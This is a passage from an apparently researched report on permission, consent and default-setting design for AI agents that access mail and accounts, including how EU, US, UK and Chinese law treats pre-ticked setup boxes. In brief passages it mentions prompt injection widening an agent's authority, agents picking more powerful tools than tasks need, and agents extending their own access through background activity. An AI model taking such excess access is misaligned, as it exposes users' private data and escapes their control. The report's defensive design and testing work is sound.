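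Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in late 2025, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Those permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although the interface advertised only reading. For Notion, ChatGPT requested 32 methods and needed 13. ChatGPT has since gained actions that change data, so it may now need some of the extra permissions.

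Asking a language model to pick the scopes worked less well. The three commercial models in the test, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one, since MiniScope adds only 1% to 6% to the running time.

How MiniScope would work for people is less clear because the study tested only simulated users. Over three months of invented Gmail requests, 18% to 60% of requests led to a question, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

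The cost function is also open to objection. If it counts methods, permission to delete mail permanently has no higher cost than permission to list labels. Developers can set their own costs, but then someone has to decide how much worse deleting is than reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If one set exposes the user's contacts, another exposes their calendar, and both have the same cost, the calculation provides no basis for choosing between them.

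MiniScope also can't control what an agent does within a scope. An agent with permission to answer buyers could still have sent Robb's address. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes authorising single operations, so that a request to pay Bob $100 permits only that transfer. The user sees no permission screen, because the request itself is the authorisation. But software has to derive the operation from ordinary language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this step can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may cover more than the user intended.

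### Separating reading, sending, spending and deleting

A connection screen could have separate switches for reading, sending, spending and deleting instead of a single switch for all four, so that Nora could turn on only reading. Telling an agent to use its powers sparingly is a poor substitute. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a weaker tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

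The switches are easier to design than to connect to tools, because developers don't label tools by their consequences. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had a language model label 120 tools from their names and descriptions. Its labels exactly matched human annotators' labels for 72.5% of the tools, while labels derived from broad OAuth-style levels (read, write and admin) matched for only 16.7%. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary by themselves. A vendor could have people check the labels for its most popular connectors, but not for every tool a user might add.

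The four categories are also broad, which may be one reason Yan's participants mostly answered "ask" and so postponed their decisions. Yan suggests letting the agent propose narrower rules. If Nora keeps approving messages to her sister, the agent could offer a rule that covers only her sister and keep asking about new recipients. Nora should have to confirm the rule, since she may have approved the messages only because she was tired.

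Yan proposes a short countdown for actions the user can undo. For example, the agent announces that it will archive 12 newsletters and goes ahead unless the user cancels. This fits what Salerno and colleagues heard from programmers, who cared whether they could reverse an action and work out afterwards what had happened. A countdown doesn't protect a user who is asleep, so the undo button has to keep working until the morning.

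Separate switches can still allow dangerous combinations. Reading a bank balance and posting to Slack are each fairly safe, but Mac's bots could do both. A flow should ask the user again when a new connection would let private data reach a public or shared outlet. Ten connected services make 45 pairs, but the flow needs to ask only about pairs that create such a route.

### Permissions that end

MiniScope discards session permissions when the conversation ends. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which scientists use AI agents on shared computers. The gateway similarly issues a new credential, limited to that user, every time a session starts. This works well for a scientist who logs in to work, but less well for a household agent that runs all week.

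The case for making access expire rests on a distinction in *CreepScope* (2026) between checking each action and keeping access minimal over time. Suppose Nora lets an agent read her passport scan in May to book a flight. She may have permitted every action the agent takes, yet it can still open the scan in September. Checking individual actions won't catch this leftover access until the agent uses it, and perhaps not even then.

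Fixed end dates produce many renewal requests. If ten connections each expire after 30 days, Nora has to renew about 120 times a year, and she would soon do it by habit. McAteer's support bot would stop every month until he noticed. Counting the days from the last use is less disruptive, because a working bot keeps its access while a forgotten connection lapses. But the vendor must not count background activity as use, or an agent that scans the mailbox every night for things to suggest would keep extending its own permission indefinitely.

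Users also need a way to end an agent's access early. Today's disconnect buttons often leave something behind, such as a saved sign-in, an old session or saved memories. A button that fully disconnected the agent would revoke its token at the service, close its sessions, stop its scheduled jobs and then show what data it still holds, with an option to delete that data.

Overlapping permissions make this harder. In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, removing one permission may not end the access, because another may still cover it. Suppose Nora lets an agent read her calendar for October, then later gives it permission to read the whole year. If she removes the October permission, the agent can still read October. The screen should therefore show what the agent can still do, not just which permission was removed. The software could confirm this by attempting the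 action, as Michael and Roesner did by hand in their walkthroughs.

Users may also forget that a connection exists. A list of connections with the date of last use, sent every few months, would remind them.

### An account of the agent's own

Bell describes Muse as having a separate email address, whereas agents usually get access to the user's inbox. Nora forwards only the messages she wants handled, so the agent never sees the rest of her ten years of mail. This also protects the privacy of the people who wrote to her, except those whose messages she forwards. If the agent replies from its own address, recipients can tell that the reply isn't from Nora herself.

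Spending can work the same way. An agent with a prepaid card that holds $100 can lose at most $100, whatever a web page leads it to buy.

In organisations, separate accounts for agents are closer to standard advice. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity (an account the organisation issues and controls) and narrow role-based permissions may reach sensitive data that nobody meant it to have. *Pegasus AI Studio* instead runs agents under the scientist's own identity, so the facility can trace every job to a person and limit it to that person's rights. Either approach can work, but with the second, the logs must also show whether the person or the agent acted.

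The main objection to a separate mailbox is that it prevents the agent from doing much of what people want. TechRadar's reviewer was pleased that Muse found a message he had missed, which he wouldn't have known to forward. An agent with only its own mailbox couldn't have sorted Yue's inbox either. Forwarding rules help with predictable mail, such as airline confirmations. The agent's address also needs a list of permitted senders, or anyone who learns the address can send the agent instructions. A separate account is therefore a good starting point for people who want help with particular errands, but not for those who want an agent to watch everything.

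### Questions with nothing selected

An active choice would replace a preselected "yes" with two equal buttons. In the 2002 experiments on survey invitations, this change barely lowered agreement, so vendors would probably lose few connections that people want. They would lose more consent to uses such as training on users' mail, if users see that the way Utz's visitors saw marketing cookies.

Each such question takes time, and a screen with 15 of them would be worse than sensible defaults. It makes sense to ask only where people differ and a wrong guess would cause significant problems. The approval mode and storing memories from connected accounts meet both conditions, but the time zone doesn't.

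People also need to know what each answer will do. Yan suggests showing them some of the actions the agent would ask about and estimating how many questions there would be. For Nora, "ask me about everything" could show "about 1,200 questions a month", and "ask before sending, spending, deleting or sharing" could show "about 120". A vendor can't know these numbers on the first day, but it could start with the average for similar users and correct the estimates after a week.

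Requiring an active choice doesn't make users better informed, and a user in a hurry may press whichever button is nearer. The vendor can at least put the buttons in random order, so that hurried users aren't systematically steered towards broad access.

### One migration, redesigned

Suppose Nora moves from one agent to another. Her old agent can read, send and delete mail. It holds two API keys, one for the model it runs on and one for an image service she no longer uses. It also has an allowlist of 30 commands and an automatic approval mode. Importers like the ones in Hermes and OpenClaw can move much of this after she answers a question or two.

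A more careful importer would start by checking the old agent's log. Suppose the log shows that 12 of the 30 commands only read files and ran in the past month, four change files or send data, five can run any code, and nine haven't run for 90 days.

| Item | Treatment | Questions during migration | Later questions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail access | Ask again and narrow to reading | 1 | 2 |
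| Key for the model | Ask again, with a new key and a spending cap | 1 | 0 |
| Key for the image service | Drop | 0 | 1 |
| 12 commands that only read | Copy after Nora confirms the list | 1 | 0 |
| 4 commands that change or send | Ask again at next use | 0 | 4 |
| 5 commands that can run any code | Drop | 0 | Depends on the approval mode |
| 9 unused commands | Drop | 0 | 9 |
| Automatic approval mode | Ask again, with nothing selected | 1 | 0 |
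| The old agent's own access | Ask a week later whether to end it | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 17 |

Nora reconnects her mailbox through the mail service instead of copying the old token, so each agent has its own access and she can revoke one agent's access without breaking the other's. She doesn't grant permission to send or delete mail until a task requires it.

She has to supply the model key during setup, because the new agent doesn't run without it. To create a new key, she has to visit the provider's website, but the new key can have its own spending cap, and revoking the old key later won't stop the new agent.

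The 12 reading commands keep any limits they had, such as access to only a particular folder. Nora sees these commands on one screen, each with a plain description. She approved all of them before, so a single confirmation seems enough. The five commands that can run any code get no standing grant, because it would let them bypass any checks the new agent has.

The importer ignores the name of the old approval mode, since "auto" can mean that a model reviews each action in one product and that there is no review in another. Nora chooses a mode again from descriptions of what the new agent will do.

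Nora answers four questions on the day. This takes a little over two minutes at 33 seconds each, the median for well-explained requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If the importer asked about everything separately, she would face 36 questions (three for mail, two for keys, 30 for commands and one for the mode) and need about 20 minutes. The redesign can produce up to 17 more questions later, but nine of those concern commands she had stopped using and may never come up. Approvals under her chosen mode are extra in either design.

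People who carefully tuned their old agent will find this annoying, and with some reason. A link labelled "Review and keep more" could let them restore individual items. It shouldn't offer a button that restores everything at once, since most people would probably press it and the redesign would then achieve nothing.

### Who should choose the defaults?

The redesign asks only four questions because someone has already answered many others. They decided that reading comes before sending, that a command is dropped after 90 days without use, and which commands "only read". Nora never sees these decisions, although she could make them herself, as could the vendor, an administrator or a model.

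The vendor has the most information, since it can see which permissions go unused and which settings people reverse after a week. But it also gains when users connect more and the agent interrupts less. To limit the effect of that incentive, the vendor could ask a random sample of new users to choose with nothing preselected, publish the answers, and preselect only what a large majority chose. A majority can still be wrong about a setting it doesn't understand, so this works best for settings that are easy to reverse.

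Nora knows her own circumstances, such as which contact is a journalist or an ex-husband, but people aren't especially good at deciding what an agent needs. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant and asked each 20 questions about sharing data with its tools. In five of them, the assistant also requested data it didn't need. At least once, 97% of participants shared more than the task required, and 91.1% withheld something it did require. When people believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. They were far more careful with some things than others, and withheld a child's name in 65% of cases.

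Participants' answers also varied by subject. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and 22.2% of finance requests, so a single default for both would suit few people.

An administrator has more time and training than either, and can test an agent before anyone depends on it. But an administrator doesn't know what each employee is trying to do, and a careless approval applies to all of them. Most households also have no administrator.

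The remaining option is a model that could learn what each user wants and spare them the questions. Wu and colleagues built such a predictor from two parts. The first finds participants who gave similar answers and uses their responses to predict the user's missing ones. The second is a language model that receives those predictions along with the user's age range, education, gender, attitudes to privacy and AI, and past decisions. The predictor's accuracy depends heavily on how much data it has about the user and how often it is allowed to withhold a prediction.

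| What the predictor has to go on | Requests it decides | Accuracy | Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available history | All | 85.1% | 149 | 0 |
| All available history, confident cases only | 25.9% | 94.4% | About 15 | 741 |
| Answers to one to four earlier queries | All | 77.7% | 223 | 0 |
| No history | All | 66.9% | 331 | 0 |

The 94.4% figure therefore covers about a quarter of requests, and the user still has to answer the rest.

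The predictor has no history at setup, so the last row applies. In the test data, users allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. A program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the predictor, but it would have shared everything users wanted to keep private. The predictor wrongly shared 30.6% of that data, which is better but still too much for a system that decides who sees a bank statement.

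The test was also easier than real use. It left out people who gave few firm answers, which reduced the sample to 181, and it counted only requests that the remaining participants had answered with "always" or "never". More than half of the answers to ordinary requests were some form of "ask me next time", and those are the cases where people most need help. The study covered only sharing data, not deleting files or spending money.

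*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing ways to involve users in permissions. The researchers tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

Brigham and colleagues give an example of why this is hard. Someone asks an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and perhaps only the user can tell. Suppose Nora approves this for her cousin. If the agent saves her approval as "share family plans with relatives", it would also share them with a stranger who signs as Uncle Pete. The narrower rule "share this invitation with this address" is safe but would spare her almost no later questions. No single design did best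 in every context, though input from the user made a large difference to privacy and security. The users in this study were programs, as in MiniScope, so we can't infer much from the results about how often real people would catch a bad rule.

Given this evidence, a model should propose rules and leave the user to confirm them, at least until it has seen a good number of considered answers. The vendor can reasonably set defaults for actions that are easy to undo. Sending, spending, deleting and disclosing should stay off until the user, or the administrator at work, switches them on. The vendor would still decide which actions fall into each group, so it should publish the list. Otherwise, it could classify actions as "low-risk" for its own convenience.

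### A trial of two setup flows

A vendor could test the redesign on people moving from another agent. A randomly chosen half would get a flow with a preselected "yes" to importing everything, and the other half would get the four questions. Both groups would use the same agent for 90 days. They would know they were in a study of setup, but not what the other group saw.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of success because manipulative screens can raise it. A better main outcome is whether the agent takes actions its user would have refused. Once a month, each participant would review ten of the agent's consequential actions, chosen at random, and mark any they would have refused. Suppose 10% of people mark at least one under the ordinary flow and the redesign lowers this to 8%. The trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at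 the usual 5% significance level. The 10% is a guess, which a small pilot could replace with an estimate.

People judge leniently when nothing went wrong, so the trial also needs a test that doesn't depend on hindsight. The researchers could occasionally plant a harmless imitation of a bad request, such as an email asking the agent to forward a bank statement to a made-up address. They would record whether the agent could comply, whether it asked the user first, and how the user answered.

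A flow could do well on both measures by making the agent useless, so the trial should also count tasks that failed for lack of permission and the minutes users spent on questions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring such false denials and the burden on users, along with delays and whether usable records survive. It would also be useful to measure how much of the granted access went unused for 90 days, whether participants can say if their agent is able to delete mail, and whether the agent loses access when they disconnect it. Feelings of control should count for little, since Yan's participants felt in control under every design.

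Some people, perhaps the least patient, will abandon the longer flow. Excluding them from the analysis would make the redesign look safer than it is, because the careful users would remain. Including them could also make it look safer, because someone who has given up on an agent suffers no unwanted actions. The researchers should analyse everyone they assigned to a flow and report the number who gave up beside the main result.

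A vendor has an interest in the outcome, so it should register the analysis in advance and let outsiders run it. The two flows differ in many ways, so the trial couldn't show which change mattered. Adding a third group, which gets the ordinary flow with only the preselection removed, would show how much of the difference came from the default.

The software should also log the last human decision behind each consequential action. If people in the redesigned flow press "always allow" for sending and deleting within three weeks, they will have given their agents the same power as the other group did, only later. Comparing the unwanted actions taken by the two groups' agents after that point would show whether waiting helped people choose better.

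## What does existing law require of these flows?

A vendor could run the trial described above, find that its ordinary flow led to more unwanted actions, and keep that flow anyway. Whether that is legal depends largely on where its users live. The EU, the United States and the UK have no law specifically for AI agents' setup screens, so regulators have to apply older rules on privacy, consumer protection and product security.

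One screen can serve as a test case for all of them. Nora installs an agent, and its setup screen has a ticked box labeled "Let your assistant read and send email, and remember what it learns". She presses "Continue", then "Allow" in Google's consent window. From then on, the vendor keeps notes from her mailbox on its servers.

### When a ticked box counts as consent

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and consent is one of six. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must show it by a clear affirmative act. Under the regulation's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

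The leading case on pre-ticked boxes concerned Planet49, a German company that ran an online lottery. To enter, people had to tick an empty box that allowed advertisers to contact them. A second box, already ticked, allowed cookies that tracked them across advertisers' websites, though they could untick it and still enter. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) held that the second box did not obtain valid consent. According to IPPT's summary, *Pre-checked checkbox does not validly constitute consent for the use of cookies* (2019), consent isn't valid if users must deselect a box to refuse it.

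The court reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who left the box ticked had read the text beside it, or even noticed it. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to the cookies either. An older directive governed part of the case, but the court added that the GDPR expressly requires active consent, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter.

Nora's "Continue" is much like the lottery button. She pressed it to finish the setup, so the vendor can't treat it as consent to everything ticked above it. Her click on "Allow" is stronger evidence of consent, because it was an affirmative act in a window about her mail. But that window lists what Google will release to the vendor, not the vendor's plan to keep notes, so she still hasn't consented to that part of the box.

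The vendor could reply that it doesn't need consent, because a company may also process data it needs to perform a contract. An agent can't find an invoice in a mailbox without reading mail, so that argument is reasonable for tasks Nora requests, but it is much weaker for lasting notes about mail she never mentioned.

The argument also fails for health, religion, politics and the other subjects that the GDPR calls special categories, because a contract isn't enough for these and the vendor will usually need explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that this stricter rule applies to mixed data collected in bulk if even one item is sensitive. Ten years of mail probably includes a letter from a doctor, and an agent can't set that letter aside before reading it. A vendor that wants access to the whole mailbox therefore has a strong legal reason to ask Nora for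 her explicit consent.

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Nora connected her mailbox with two clicks, so a vendor that hides "disconnect" three menus deep probably doesn't comply. After she withdraws, she can demand that the vendor delete her data if it has no other legal basis for keeping it. Products that disconnect the account but leave the memories for the user to find and delete separately only partly meet these requirements.

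In a migration, consent doesn't carry over from one vendor to the next, because people consent to processing by a particular company. If Nora let her old vendor store notes about her mail, the new vendor can't rely on that permission, even if the importer copies it. Her old agent might also accept the new agent's screen for her. In a 2020 case about the phone company Orange in Romania, sales staff had ticked a consent box before customers signed, and the Court of Justice held that such a contract did not prove consent. That case involved the company's own staff, and nobody seems to have settled whether a click by the user's own software, under the instruction "bring my things across", expresses the user's wishes.

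### Only what is necessary, by default

Article 25 of the GDPR may matter more than consent, because it applies whichever legal basis the vendor relies on. By default, a company may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) hold companies accountable for the default settings they choose, so a vendor can't defend a broad default by saying that users could have narrowed it in a menu.

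Regulators have enforced this rule. In 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default, even though users could change the setting.

If Nora signed up for a daily summary of her mail, the vendor needs to read recent messages. It doesn't need ten years of them or a lasting memory of what her sister wrote about a divorce, so those permissions should be off by default. If she signed up for an assistant that handles her correspondence, the vendor can justify asking for much more.

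Article 25 is better suited to an agent's permissions to read and remember than to its permissions to act. It limits how much personal data a company processes, but the danger of an agent that can send or delete mail comes mostly from what it does with data it already has. An automatic approval mode may add very little data processing, so a vendor could comply with Article 25 and still let the agent write to Nora's employer without asking her.

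### Europe's newer digital laws

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act appears to ban dark patterns. Online platforms may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to ODPA's *Beyond our shores* (2025), a digest from Guernsey's privacy regulator, the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 after finding that its paid blue tick "deceives users" because X didn't meaningfully verify who was behind an account. The decision also covered other breaches of the act.

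The ban doesn't cover most agents, for two reasons. It applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store information for users and spread it to the public, as a marketplace does. A private assistant generally isn't one. The ban also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. Nora's box concerns her personal data, so the GDPR would apply instead even if her agent came from a platform.

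The directive on unfair practices, the more useful of the two consumer rules, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by any business that deals with consumers. It would apply if the vendor wrote that the agent "only organises your inbox" and then used the mail to build an advertising profile.

The Digital Markets Act limits how often the largest companies can ask for consent. A designated gatekeeper, such as Google or Meta, needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from one of its main services with data from another. If the user refuses, the company may ask again for the same purpose only once within a year. A gatekeeper's agent would break this rule if it asked every morning to use someone's search history. The rule doesn't apply to start-ups, but the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given could still limit how often their agents ask.

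The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, is unlikely to apply to Nora's screen. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also materially distort someone's behaviour, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A pre-ticked box involves no AI, and most people who leave it ticked suffer no serious harm. The ban could apply if the agent itself persuaded a hesitant user to connect a bank account by inventing a security threat, and the user then lost their savings.

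The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating setup, because it requires manufacturers to sell products with digital elements in a secure default configuration. This duty starts on 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report exploited weaknesses since September 2026. The act would cover an agent that people install on a phone or computer, along with any of the vendor's remote systems that the agent can't work without. An agent that runs entirely on a website mostly falls outside the act.

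It is uncertain whether a broad mailbox permission makes a configuration insecure. The act doesn't mention connectors or approval modes, but it requires products to process only the data they need and to limit their attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in. A prompt injection can do far more harm through an agent that can read, send and delete mail than through one that can only read it. A regulator could therefore argue that sending and deleting should be off by default. A vendor could answer that Nora authorised the access, so it was not insecure.

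The act's rule on removing and transferring data fits migration better. Users must be able to remove all their data and settings easily and permanently, and if they can transfer data to another product, the transfer must be secure. An importer that leaves copies of API keys in the old agent's folder may not meet that standard.

### The United States

American federal law has no general rule that a company must ask before it uses a person's agent to read their mail. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair. A deceptive practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

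A plainly worded box passes the first test fairly easily. Under the second, the vendor would argue that Nora could have avoided any injury by unticking the box. The FTC would have a stronger case if the screen concealed what the box does.

The FTC brought a case over email access against Unrollme, which offered to clean up people's subscriptions and needed access to their email accounts. When some users balked at the request, the company told them it wouldn't touch their personal mail. But according to the FTC, it passed their emailed receipts to its parent company, which sold market research based on them. The FTC objected to the false reassurance, not to the breadth of access. The 2019 settlement barred such misstatements and required the company to delete some of the receipts, but it included no fine.

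The FTC has also challenged defaults directly. In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle claims by the FTC and New Jersey that it had tracked what people watched through a feature that was on by default and had an uninformative name. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to turn voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers. These settlements bind only those companies, but they show that the FTC can treat a setting as an injury if people couldn't be expected to notice it or if it exposes children to harm.

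The largest American case about an enrolment flow ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscription. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It also required Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, in place of wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and to make cancelling as easy as signing up.

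That remedy would suit an agent's setup screen well, but the law behind it mostly wouldn't apply. The FTC relied on a statute about online subscriptions, which requires clear terms and express consent before a company charges someone. It doesn't cover free access to a mailbox. It could apply to an agent that takes a payment card for free use, as Muse does, if a user moved to a paid plan without clear terms and consent. Under its general powers, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has had more trouble getting money back for consumers.

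California's privacy regulations go further and require symmetry, which means the more private option can't take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. A choice between "Accept all" and "More information" fails, and so does a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later". Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent, and the company's intentions alone don't determine whether a design is a dark pattern. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its cookie tool took two steps to refuse and one to accept. ODPA notes that failures in opt-out tools have been a central focus of the state's enforcement.

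However, the symmetry rule applies only when the law requires consent or gives people a choice, and California mostly lets companies collect data until someone objects. The vendor may therefore read Nora's mail to provide the service she expects without getting legally valid consent. The law classes the contents of email as sensitive, so she has a right to limit some other uses. The vendor would need her consent to use the mail for something she wouldn't expect, and the ticked box would probably not provide it.

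### The UK and China

The UK kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, including the definition of consent and the duty on default settings, so UK law would treat Nora's box in much the same way. The UK's privacy and competition regulators warned jointly in 2023 that default settings and bundled consent can break the law. Since April 2025, the competition authority has been able to fine companies for unfair commercial practices without going to court. That makes British consumer rules quicker to enforce than most European ones.

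China's Personal Information Protection Law has required voluntary, explicit and informed consent since 2021, with separate consent for sensitive data. A company cannot deny someone service for withholding consent unless it needs the data to provide that service. A January 2026 draft would spell this out for apps (Jiang, 2026, *Draft proposes apps get clear consent for data usage*). A single checkbox that covers reading, sending and remembering mail looks hard to reconcile with these rules.

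China has also gone further than the others in writing policy specifically for agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, jointly issued guidelines on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives a full translation. The guidelines call for clearly separating decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. They also say that users should keep the right to know what an agent does by itself and the final word on it, and that agents should not exceed what the user authorised.

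This division is close to the thesis under test, since it concerns which decisions a person must still make after setup. But the guidelines don't assign any particular action to a group, so sending an email could belong in any of the three. They also reserve filing, testing and recalls for sensitive sectors, and leave office work and daily entertainment mostly to self-assessment and platform rules. Nora's mailbox would probably fall under these lighter requirements.

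Phones with built-in agents now need separate approval from China's industry ministry to connect to networks. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes the dispute that followed when the first phone with an agent in its operating system appeared in late 2025. The Nubia NaviX Ultra, with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, was the first to get approval, in late August 2026, and four more phones followed on 29 September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*. The approval covers telecommunications equipment, and nothing in Yicai's report suggests that the ministry assessed what the setup screens preselect.

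Hong Kong, which has its own privacy law, relies on advice. Its privacy commissioner's checklist for organisations and individuals (PCPD, 2026) begins with defining the purposes for which an agent will collect and use personal data. The checklist draws on a security guide that a mainland standards committee published in July.

The penalties differ more than the principles do.

| Rule | In force | Effect on Nora's ticked box | Highest penalty |
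|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, consent | 2018 | It isn't consent | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, defaults | 2018 | Access the purpose doesn't need must start off | €10 million or 2% |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | 2024 | Probably none | 6% |
| AI Act, manipulation | 2025 | None in ordinary cases | €35 million or 7% |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 | Uncertain, and only for installed agents | €15 million or 2.5% |
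| FTC's general powers | Long established | Unlawful if misleading or unfair | Usually no fine for a first offence |
| California's privacy law | 2020 | Fails where the law requires consent | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
| UK GDPR and consumer law | 2021 and 2025 | Much as in the EU | £17.5 million or 4%, and 10% under consumer law |
| China's privacy law | 2021 | Probably not valid consent | 50 million yuan or 5% |

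Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage, the EU and UK limits are whichever is higher for a large company.

### Ireland steps in on private mail

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority under the GDPR for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, is the most direct intervention so far on agents that connect to mailboxes. The commission warns that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of a person's most private data.

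The regulator is also concerned about people who write to an agent's user. Someone who writes to Nora is unlikely to know that she uses an agent, or that it may read and process what they send.

Several of the companies had planned to train their AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but they committed not to after talks with the Data Protection Commission. The regulator believes such training seriously intrudes on the privacy of users and non-users and doesn't comply with the GDPR, and it promises further action if necessary. Several companies also made commitments about training on special categories of data, such as health records, though talks on that continue. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes that the regulator didn't name the companies, so Nora can't check whether her vendor is among them.

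The commitments cover only training. A company can honour them and still show Nora a pre-ticked box that gives its agent access to ten years of her mail, keep notes on her friends, and send messages without asking her. The regulator says it will continue to look at other issues with agents, but it has not published any requirements for the setup flow.

The Data Protection Commission could influence those flows less visibly. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how, outside formal inquiries, the regulator's supervisors work with companies that come to them voluntarily before launching a product, to build in data protection by design and by default. Advice at that stage can change a screen before anyone sees it, which costs much less than a fine five years later. But outsiders can't easily tell what the regulator asked for or what the company refused.

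### Do Gmail's defaults follow the law?

Gmail is a rare example of one company setting the same default differently by region. Its "smart features" let Google's software use people's mail to suggest text, sort messages, add flights to a calendar, or summarise and draft with Gemini. They give access to Google's own software, not an outside agent, but the decision is similar.

Google states that the settings are off by default for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK, Switzerland and Japan. According to its page for administrators, Google turns the features on by default for organisations in all other regions, though administrators can set a different default and users can override it. The lawyer Jackson (2026) reports in *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* that the features are also on for personal accounts in the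 United States unless the user has turned them off.

This is good evidence that law changes defaults. Google has the same commercial interest in the US as in the EU, but the EU, the UK and Switzerland all explicitly require companies to limit data processing by default. Japan doesn't have quite the same requirement, but its telecommunications law strictly protects the secrecy of communications, which may explain why the features are off by default there too. A broad privacy law alone doesn't seem to be enough, since South Korea and Brazil both have one and the features are on by default in both countries.

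Practice doesn't always match the law. In *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, Brinkmann (2025) reports that he found Gemini's features switched on in one of his accounts, although Google says they are off by default for users in the EU. He may have agreed at some point and forgotten, or the default may have failed. Nouwens and colleagues found that many British websites kept pre-ticked boxes in their cookie notices after the GDPR took effect. A regulator can check one Google setting more easily than thousands of websites, and Google has more to lose than those sites do.

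We can't infer from a different default how many people end up with the features on. Google's earlier help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, says that where administrators chose no setting, users in Europe and Japan got a pop-up asking them to choose. Many of them may have agreed. Google could settle the question by publishing the share of users in each region who have the features on.

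European users who accept also allow more than the label suggests. Google relies on consent to provide the features. Once someone turns them on, Google may also use their mail to improve the features, relying on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require asking the user. Google may keep what it has learned this way after the user turns the setting off. It is unclear how this fits with the commitments in Ireland, because the regulator named no companies and Google's own example of such learning involves aggregated data.

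### Consent for other people

Regional defaults depend on the mailbox owner's region. If Omar writes from Dublin to Nora in Ohio, her settings determine what happens to his message. Jackson makes the same point about accountants and doctors who have smart features turned on, and adds that no American court has ruled that anyone had to warn the sender.

Nora can't consent for Omar under the GDPR. Her own use of the agent is probably exempt as a purely personal activity, but the exemption doesn't extend to the vendor. For Omar's ordinary messages, the vendor could claim a legitimate interest that outweighs his. If he mentions his cancer treatment, the vendor can't rely on that basis and has no practical way to get his explicit consent. The vendor should normally also tell him that it holds his data, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A strict reading would make almost any mailbox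 agent unlawful, and would raise legal problems for older tools that scan mail too. Regulators have so far avoided that conclusion, but they haven't explained which uses of a correspondent's mail are acceptable.

American law is less strict about whose consent is needed. Federal wiretap law generally requires the consent of only one party to a conversation. California requires everyone's consent, but its rule was written for eavesdropping on messages in transit, and courts would have to decide whether it covers an agent that reads messages after they arrive.

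### Purposes too broad to specify

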